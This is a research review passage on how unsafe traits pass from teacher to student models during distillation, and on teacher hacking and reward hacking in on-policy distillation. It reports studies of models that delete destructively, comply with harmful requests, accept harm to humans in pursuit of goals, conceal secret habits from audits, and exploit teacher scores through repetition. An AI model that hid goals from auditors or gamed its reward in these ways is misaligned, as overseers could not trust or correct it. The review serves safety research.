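Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a harmful trait, the habit of deleting things, rather than a harmless one like a taste for owls. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, then had this teacher model write plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

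The students then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where they could choose between deletion and a reversible action. In one version they only wrote a plan, while in the other they could investigate first and their tool calls ran in a simulated environment. The matched control was a student whose teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks, with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

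| Measure | Original model | Matched control | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive first action, plan only | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| Destructive first action, tools that run | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Episodes that ended in destruction | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The rise of 34.3 points in the first row overstates the transfer. Fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that immediately committed to one action, and students that copy this style will sometimes commit to a destructive one. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also reached 16.4%. This effect nearly disappeared when the agents could investigate first. The gap of 20.0 points over the matched control is a better estimate of what the teacher's habit contributed.

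The estimate is still rough, since three training runs of the plan-only student gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. An AI auditor removed just one of the 1,200 filtered plans, and retraining without it raised the lowest run from 8.8% to 27.8%. One plan is unlikely to have mattered that much, so most of the change is probably noise.

The filter may have leaked information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the surviving prompts were an unusual selection. Each plan could look innocent while the collection as a whole revealed what was missing. This cannot be the full explanation, because larger models inherited the habit even though the filter kept most of their data. Students still nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

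### Measuring the share that transfers

A student's rate of bad behaviour means little without the teacher's. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, therefore divide one change by the other:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

$S$ is the share of harmful requests that a student complies with, and $T$ is the same share for a teacher. The researchers steered two teachers away from refusing, at several strengths, and trained students on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. A control student learned from the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

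| Model | Steering strength | Student complied | Teacher complied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 2% | 1% | – |
| Llama-2 | 0.15 | 5% | 45% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 0.20 | 25% | 94% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 33% | 97% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 6% | 4% | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 25% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 41% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 92% | 0.61 |

A Llama-2 teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests had almost no effect on its student, while a Qwen2.5 teacher that complied with 59% had a large effect, so no single ratio will predict how much of a trait a new student will inherit. The ratios are also imprecise because they come from only 100 test prompts. The researchers discarded repetitive or broken answers but did not search the rest for signs of the trait. They also didn't test whether steering in a random direction would weaken refusals.

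### When the teacher only scores

In on-policy distillation, the student writes all the text, so there is no teacher-written text to filter. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* that misalignment still transfers. The teacher models had learned to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. Each student started from the same original model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts.

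For each token the student writes, the training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. Suppose the student writes "probably" where it gave the word a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 15%. The signal is log 1.5, or about 0.41, so training makes the word more likely there. The sentence is harmless, but thousands of such adjustments move the student towards a model that gives harmful advice.

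The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training | Varied everyday prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching all the teacher's probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The first column is less surprising than it looks because the everyday prompts asked for advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries, the same kinds of task as in the test. The effect was much smaller in the maths column, which is closer to the owl experiment, even though there were more than six times as many examples. Removing misaligned answers from the student's own text before each update did not change the final rate.

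In distillation, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities, so the team could vary each separately. A teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced students that were misaligned about 52% of the time, whether it scored answers from a similar model or from one misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports-summary model was the teacher and the medical-tutoring model wrote the answers, the rate was 13%. Training misaligned students with an aligned teacher brought them back close to normal.

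A teacher's probabilities can also carry a trait that doesn't show in its text. Tang and colleagues found that when a Pythia teacher had a favourite animal, words related to that animal were among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. The student could learn from these words without writing them. Leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned a numerical task from its teacher's probabilities on unrelated text. A student trained only on the sampled text learned the format of the answers but did no better than guessing the average.

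### Imprinting across model families

Tang and Yen use "imprinting" for a shift in behaviour that depends on which teacher a student had. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. The students came from other model families or an older Qwen generation.

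In tests where an agent had to choose between its goal and human safety, the harm-avoiding teacher chose safety 56% of the time and the harm-accepting one 25%. The table gives the same measure for their students.

| Student and training | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, on the teacher's text | 59% | 31% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on the teacher's text | 52% | 28% |
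| Qwen2.5-7B, on the teacher's scores only | 36% | 28% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on the teacher's scores only | 43% | 33% |

The gap between students trained on text was 75–88% as large as the gap between their teachers, even though the models had different starting weights. Training on scores alone produced a smaller but still significant gap. A Mistral teacher had weaker effects and barely changed Granite. Standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests showed no consistent pattern for either teacher.

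Much of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5, compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens. The gap remained when another model reworded the answers. Because the signal persisted through both a change of model and a rewording, it probably does not depend only on one network's weights. Some of it may be ordinary meaning, spread too thinly for a reader to notice.

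### Censorship that did not transfer

In contrast to these results, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report a null result from a realistic setting in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids politically sensitive subjects. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the student model was expected to inherit some censorship through a kind of subliminal learning. All three researchers work for CTGT, which released finance models from the project.

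To measure this, the researchers paired each question about China with a similar one about another country, for example matching the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. On 76 political pairs, the teacher's answers scored 45.45 points higher on the questions about China. The student's gap was −1.39 points and the untrained model's was 0.43, a difference that chance could easily explain.

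DeepSeek and GPT-OSS had different starting weights, and financial problems are a narrow kind of data. Both are reasons to expect that censorship would not transfer. A commenter in the discussion *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* gave a weaker reason, calling the result self-evident because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The number lists contained nothing about owls, yet they transferred a preference for them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) likewise found that maths solutions alone did not transfer much of an animal preference from Qwen to Llama, although a mixture with general chat did.

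Censorship is also conditional, since it appears only on certain topics. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the behavior, although the teacher had also learned it less thoroughly. *Beyond Owls* did transfer backdoors, which are conditional too, but it did so using the teacher's probabilities. CTGT's result is good evidence that this student did not pick up this trait from this data, but it may not hold for a student that shares its teacher's weights or learns from broader text.

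### The distillation double bind

Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research propose a way to benefit whether or not misalignment transfers through distillation. Suppose developers have a powerful model that may be misaligned and clever enough to pass their tests. They distil it into a weaker model that they trust. If the misalignment transfers, the student may be worse at hiding it, which would expose the teacher. If it doesn't, the weaker model becomes more capable and the developers can still trust it. The researchers call this the distillation double bind. The plan fails if the student inherits both the misalignment and enough skill to conceal it.

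They tested the two halves separately. In the first test, the teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers had given each one a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests, and then trained it to deny the habit. The students were copies of the original model trained on the teachers' probabilities for answers to ordinary chat prompts. When asked directly about hidden goals, the teachers confessed in 22% of answers on average and the students in 65%, using the checkpoint at which each student confessed most often. Students of a teacher without a secret almost never "confessed" to 12 of the 14 habits.

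One habit was to become peppier over the course of a conversation. A single answer can't show that change, yet over 80% of the student models' answers described it. For some habits, confessions rose and then fell during training, as if the student learned the habit first and the instruction to keep it secret later.

A smaller student, Llama-3.1-8B, confessed in only 18% of answers, a lower rate than the teachers'. The researchers therefore now suggest distilling a suspect model into its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. That checkpoint shares the teacher's weights, but it may also have some of the skills needed to evade an audit.

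A clean audit of a student model is weak evidence that its teacher is safe, unless such audits detect most misaligned teachers. Suppose a teacher has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and auditing its student never flags an aligned teacher. If the method detects 90% of misaligned teachers, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects only 20%, the chance is still about 8%.

In the second half, a Qwen model prompted to love a particular animal taught Llama-3.3-70B maths. The researchers removed any mention of the animal and tried several ways to keep the maths skill without the preference.

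| Change to the training data | Stated animal preference | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Reword the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Reword the answers in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Reword each whole answer | 5% | 53% |
| Use 1,000 examples 16 times, not 16,000 once | 2% | about the same as with no change |

Training repeatedly on fewer examples reduced transfer the most, though nobody has established why. This may not work for on-policy distillation, where Tang and colleagues found that reusing a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the transfer they got from 20,000. Inoculation prompting also reduced transfer, but only when the prompt named the animal precisely.

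The researchers did not test the dilemma itself. Nobody has yet built a test model whose ability to evade audits depends on skills a weaker student would lack.

### From implanted traits to learned hacks

The teacher models in these experiments got their traits from prompts, fine-tuning or steering. A teacher that had overoptimised a reward model would differ from them in ways that could make hidden transfer stronger or weaker.

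The theorem covers any small change to the weights, whatever produced it. If a small training step raised a teacher's average score from a reward model, then training a student to imitate that teacher on any data should slightly raise the student's score too. The gain could come from better answers or from hacks, and the theorem applies to both. But real preference training takes many steps, so the guarantee may no longer hold by the end.

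If the steering account is right, hidden transfer should be easiest for traits that a single direction captures. Flattery is a plausible candidate, since König and colleagues cite work that reduced sycophancy by steering. Persuasively defending a wrong answer when the model can't find the right one is a more conditional habit, and may transfer less readily through unrelated data. A student model could still copy this habit directly from the teacher's arguments.

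How a teacher model acquires a trait can affect how much of it passes to students, even when the trait looks equally strong in the teacher. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to favour an animal using documents that stated the preference. When the statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up substantially less of the preference. Prasanna and colleagues saw a similar contrast in students' confession rates, which averaged 65% or 7% depending on how the teachers had learned to keep their secrets. Results from a teacher with implanted flattery therefore can't be used to estimate how much would transfer from one that learned flattery from a reward model.

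Some evidence comes from models that learned to hack on their own. Askin and colleagues cite work on production training in which filtering out the reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed, but that work does not establish what happens with learned preferences. Researchers could test this by having the versions of a model from before and after RLHF solve the same maths problems, then training a fresh copy of the earlier version on each set of correct solutions. If the copy trained on the later version's solutions flattered users more, the solutions would have carried the habit. The shared-weights condition would hold because the later version was trained from the earlier one.

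## Students that exploit flaws in the teacher

In the Countdown-Code experiment, the teacher sometimes overrode a test, and Qwen2.5-7B learned from it to do the same. A student can also develop faults that its teacher rarely or never shows. A teacher only approximates the answers developers want, so closeness to the teacher is a proxy, much like a reward model's score. Training can increase that closeness beyond the point where it helps.

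### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, gave this failure its name and a definition. Let $p_k$ be the student's distribution over answers after $k$ training steps, $p_T$ the teacher's distribution, and ρ the true one, meaning the answers an ideal expert would give. Teacher hacking occurs if, as training continues,

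$$\mathrm{dist}(p_k, p_T)\ \text{falls while}\ \mathrm{dist}(p_k, \rho)\ \text{rises}$$

The distance can be any measure of how much two distributions differ, such as the KL divergence.

Suppose 30% of ideal news summaries mention a date, the teacher mentions one in 50% of its summaries, and the student starts at 10%. Training raises the student's rate towards 50%. Until it reaches 30%, the student gets closer to both the teacher's rate and the ideal rate. After that, it keeps getting closer to the teacher's rate but moves away from the ideal one.

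The usual test for overfitting can miss teacher hacking, just as it can miss reward hacking. The test looks for a student that matches its teacher on the training prompts but not on held-out ones. A student that hacks its teacher matches it on both, so the test shows progress.

Tiapkin and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the truth so that they could measure the distance to it. Gao and colleagues had similarly used a large reward model in place of human judges. Flan-T5-XL wrote answers to between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts for each of three tasks: summarising news, translating English into German and following general instructions. Smaller T5 models, with 77 to 800 million parameters, learned from these answers and then served as teachers and students. In the second stage, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities over 50 passes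 through a larger set of 200,000 to 500,000 prompts.

In the main experiment, the teacher wrote one summary per prompt in advance, and the student trained on this fixed set. On held-out prompts, the student's distance to the teacher kept falling, while its distance to Flan-T5-XL fell and then rose. Training for one to three passes over the set did no harm. When either the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass, both distances fell throughout.

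The example of the dates can't explain that last result. If the only problem were that the teacher mentions too many dates, fresh answers would bring the student to the teacher's 50% all the more reliably. The damage must depend on seeing the same answers again and again, and Tiapkin and colleagues identify a lack of variety in the data as the key factor. They tested this in three ways:

- **Fewer prompts with more answers each.** With the total number of answers fixed, the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the distance to the truth got worse. Translation was an exception, possibly because its prompts were short sentences with little variety to lose.
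- **More answers to every prompt.** Two or three answers per prompt, instead of one, reduced both distances.
- **Some fresh answers.** When the student wrote the answers for 10% of the training batches, its distance to the truth levelled off instead of rising. At 50% the problem disappeared.

In practice, teacher hacking is harder to distinguish from overfitting than its definition suggests. When the largest teacher taught the smallest student, the distance to the teacher rose slightly on held-out prompts, which is ordinary overfitting. With a mid-sized teacher, the distance stagnated, and the researchers counted this as teacher hacking even though their definition requires the distance to fall. Since repetition produced both problems and fresh answers prevented both, teacher hacking may be a form of overfitting that the usual test misses.

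Outside an experiment, developers can't measure a student's distance to the truth, but they can track its distance to the teacher. With fresh answers, this distance followed a power law, $\text{distance} = C k^{-a}$, where $k$ is the number of training passes. Its logarithm is $\log C - a \log k$, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For example, the distance might be 8 after one pass, 4 after four and 2 after sixteen. A distance of 3 after sixteen passes would lie above that line. With a fixed dataset, the curve left the straight line when teacher hacking appeared. This warning sign is easy to check because it requires only the student and the teacher. However, the curve might also bend because a small student can't copy its teacher any better, so a bend is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove hacking.

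### The teacher as a reward model

These results suggest that on-policy distillation should be safe, because the student always writes fresh answers. It can also take much less computing than reinforcement learning. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post describing the method, the developers of Qwen3 used it to reach 74.4% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours.

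The training signal for each token $y_t$ is again the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's:

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use this as its reward. Suppose there are only three possible next words, with these probabilities:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Reward if the student writes it |
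|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | 15% | −1.39 |
| "but" | 30% | 45% | 0.41 |
| "wait" | 10% | 40% | 1.39 |

If the student writes "so", the reward is log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39, and training makes that word less likely at this point in the text. The average reward, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is −0.57. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between the two models, so it is never positive and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

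A student that maximised this reward perfectly over whole answers would therefore copy the teacher exactly. This is why Thinking Machines calls the reverse divergence "unhackable". A low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) more carefully calls it "non-gameable relative to a fixed teacher, not unhackable", because the student still copies the teacher's flaws.

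Practical training does not reach even this ideal. The teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written, including text that the teacher would never have written. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student has to work out how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. It treats the problem as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives low scores to the phrases that lead to the error, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

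A student can exploit the same weakness by repeating itself. Once a paragraph has appeared several times, any language model will assign a high probability to its appearing again, so the student's and teacher's predictions match on almost every token. Suppose ordinary reasoning scores −0.3 per token, so a 500-token answer scores −150. If the student then repeats itself for 7,500 tokens at −0.01 each, the total falls to −225, but the average improves from −0.3 to about −0.03. A method that averages over tokens can favour the repetitive answer, while one that sums over them favours short answers.

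Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran into both problems in *MiniLLM*. Using the sum of the rewards still to come favoured short answers, to the point where students wrote nothing. Some students, especially small ones, also repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, which the researchers called reward hacking. They corrected for length, and when sampling the student's answers they mixed in the teacher's probabilities with a weight of 20%.

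### One pairing gains and another collapses

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a successful teacher-student pairing with a failed one. In the successful pairing, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model used as the student. In the failed pairing, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no chat training. The table gives the results on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

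| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

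The successful student gained 16.2 points and the other gained 5.2. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a modest improvement in the second student, although nearly all of its answers reached the limit. The training loss did not reveal the problem either, because it converged smoothly in both runs.

To find the cause, the researchers ranked each untrained student's answers by the average reward the teacher gave them and divided them into ten groups. The teacher JustRL-1.5B gave its highest rewards to shorter answers that were more often correct, while Qwen3-4B gave its highest to overlong, repetitive answers that were almost never correct. Such answers were rare before training, but training made them the norm. Qwen3-4B almost never writes this way itself, so a teacher that writes well can still be a poor judge of a weak student's writing. Larger Qwen3 teachers produced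 a similar failure.

In this respect, on-policy distillation behaves like RLHF, which amplifies whatever high-scoring behavior the policy already has. The successes are consistent with this. The students trained by JustRL-1.5B and a second successful teacher solved only AIME problems that the original student could also solve within 1,024 attempts. Cui and colleagues searched harder for the original student's solutions than for the trained students', so this doesn't show that any problem was beyond the trained students. But it does suggest that training improved accuracy mostly by making existing solutions more frequent.

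### A mismatch in how the models stop

Part of the collapse may have a more mundane cause. A language model ends its answer with a special stop token, and Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that pretrained students and chat-trained teachers often prefer different ones. Their experiments used the same two Qwen3 models but different training prompts.

Suppose the student gives its own stop token a probability of 80%, while the teacher gives 90% to a different stop token and only 0.1% to the student's. The reward for the student's stop token is then log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7, so the student learns not to stop. It gives the teacher's stop token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, so it almost never tries that token and doesn't learn to use it instead. In the actual experiment, the student's probability of using its own stop token fell from about 80% to nearly zero.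 Many of its answers contained the right solution early, then continued with redundant text.

Letting either token end the answer made almost no difference, because the rewards stayed the same. Adding the probabilities of the two tokens together before computing the reward did help. In the example, this changes the reward for stopping from −6.7 to about 0.1. The correction greatly reduced the growth in answer length for Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. In a run with another model, K2-Horizon, however, answers grew long again late in training for some other reason.

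This mismatch might explain much of the collapse that Cui and colleagues observed. An answer that hits the length limit never reaches a stop token, so it avoids the penalty. This may be one reason the teacher's rewards favoured such answers. The behaviour would still be reward hacking, but the flaw would be in how developers compute the reward, and they could fix it without changing the teacher.

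Larger models have similar problems. *SimpleOPD* (2026) describes growing output length, truncation and repetition in Intern-S2-Preview and, more severely, in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its remedies are to exclude special tokens from the loss and add a penalty for moving away from the student's starting point. According to *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), that penalty nearly eliminated truncation for Intern-S2, but one of the same numerical strength had no visible effect in that paper's own experiments, which used a different training objective. No single explanation or remedy covers all the reported cases.

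### Choosing which answers to learn from

Cui and colleagues tried two fixes that leave the teacher unchanged. Leaving truncated answers out of the update raised the Qwen3 student's average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%, and the student began to collapse but recovered. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning the student on examples before distillation worked better. The collapse never started and accuracy reached 16.4%, although this student also started out stronger. The example answers may also have taught it the teacher's stop token, so the improvement is consistent with either explanation. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, combined a penalty for moving away from a reference model with a mixture of training answers from different sources. This prevented collapse on several sets of mathematics problems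 and improved performance by 7.2% on average.

Two other methods, which use an automatic check of the final answer, address the broader problem that a teacher's advice can be bad for a particular student. Suppose a problem can be solved with a clever trick or a slow method. The student uses the trick 20% of the time and the slow method otherwise. It succeeds in 20% of its attempts with the trick and 60% with the slow method, so its overall accuracy is 52%. If the teacher prefers the trick 80% of the time because it can carry the trick out, a student that copies this preference drops to 28% accuracy.

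Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, prove the general result. If a student's choice of next token moves slightly towards the teacher's while the rest of its behaviour stays the same, its expected success changes in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_t, Q)$$

where $Q$ is the student's chance of success after each possible token. If the covariance is negative, the student gets closer to its teacher and worse at the task. This is the covariance formula for a trait's growth again, with the teacher's log-ratio as the reward and success as the trait.

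In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) filter out answers for which the teacher's reward and the correctness check disagree. Training keeps a correct answer only if its average reward is zero or more, and a wrong answer only if its average reward is zero or less. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised two Qwen3 students' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9% and from 44.3% to 49.4%. On programming, the gain was 3.9 points.

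The filter discarded 49% of answers in one setting and 68% in another. The discarded answers were mostly correct ones. In the first setting, about 94% of all answers had a negative average reward, so wrong answers with a positive reward can have made up at most 6 of those 49 points. A negative reward is normal even with an excellent teacher, because the student's average reward is never positive. It doesn't mean that the teacher's advice on that answer was bad, and a test of the filter's parts supports this reading:

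| Answers used to train the larger Qwen3 student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 26.3% |
| All | 44.3% |
| All except correct answers with a negative reward | 45.3% |
| All except wrong answers with a positive reward | 45.8% |
| All except both kinds | 49.4% |
| Only those two kinds | 43.4% |

Training only on the answers the filter flagged as misleading worked almost as well as training on all the answers. The filter helps, but most of the answers it removes are useful.

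Reweighting avoids this waste. Xu and colleagues keep every token's reward but give it more weight when it agrees with the outcome (positive in a correct answer or negative in a wrong one) and less when it doesn't. The adjustment depends on how strongly the two models disagree about the token. At their setting, a token with 1,000 times the typical disagreement gets a weight of 0.73 if its reward agrees with the outcome and 0.27 if it doesn't, while an ordinary token stays very close to 0.5. The weights are then scaled to keep each answer's total influence unchanged. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 42.7% to 46.2% for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and from 48.4% to 50.8% for one with 4 billion. On programming it rose by 1.6 points. The smaller student's mathematics result is the most reliable because it averages three training runs.

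The smaller student in these experiments was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same model that collapsed in Cui and colleagues' study, and its teacher was a version of Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning. Yet ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score from 3.3% to 42.7% without any special measure to prevent collapse. This shows that a weak student from this family does not always collapse, but the cause of the better outcome is unclear because the teacher and the training prompts both differed from those in Cui and colleagues' study.

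### Why fresh answers were safe in one study and not the other

Tiapkin and colleagues found that training on the student's own answers prevented hacking, while in the failed Qwen3 pairing it led to collapse. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | T5 experiments | Failed Qwen3 pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | Already trained on answers from the true distribution | Pretrained only, with 0.2% accuracy |
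| Task | Summaries, translations and instructions | Mathematical reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens |
| Teacher's signal | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Probability of the token the student wrote |
| Measure of failure | Distance to the true distribution | Length, repetition and accuracy |

The student's starting point is probably the most important difference. Both T5 models had learned from the same source, so the teacher was scoring text much like its own. Fine-tuning the Qwen3 student first made its text more like its teacher's and prevented the collapse. Longer answers also give a student more chances to produce text that its teacher can't score reliably. The type of signal probably matters less, since *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* reports that answers also grow longer when the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities.

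The two failures also differ somewhat. Teacher hacking requires the student to come closer to its teacher. The collapsed Qwen3 student earned better token-level rewards, but 99.4% of its answers hit the limit, compared with 2.1% of its teacher's, so in that respect it had moved away from the teacher. It hacked the token-level reward, which is only a rough measure of how similar the two models' whole answers are. Fresh answers solve the problem of repeated data, but the teacher's scores can still be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

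Neither study tested whether students become misleading or unsafe. Tiapkin and colleagues measured statistical distances, and a summary can differ more from Flan-T5-XL's without being false. Their experiment also did not include preference training for the teachers, so the teachers had no reward model to exploit. Anyone who read the answers in the Qwen3 experiments would have noticed the endless repetition. Persuasive wrong answers are harder to deal with, because filtering and reweighting both need an automatic check of the answer.

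Askin and colleagues showed that on-policy distillation can pass on harmful traits from teachers deliberately trained to be misaligned, but this doesn't show whether a student would exploit a preference-trained teacher's tendency to reward persuasive errors. A simple first test could use the ranking that revealed Qwen3-4B's bias. Before any distillation, researchers could collect the student's right and wrong answers to questions with known answers, then check whether the teacher gives higher rewards to the convincing wrong ones.
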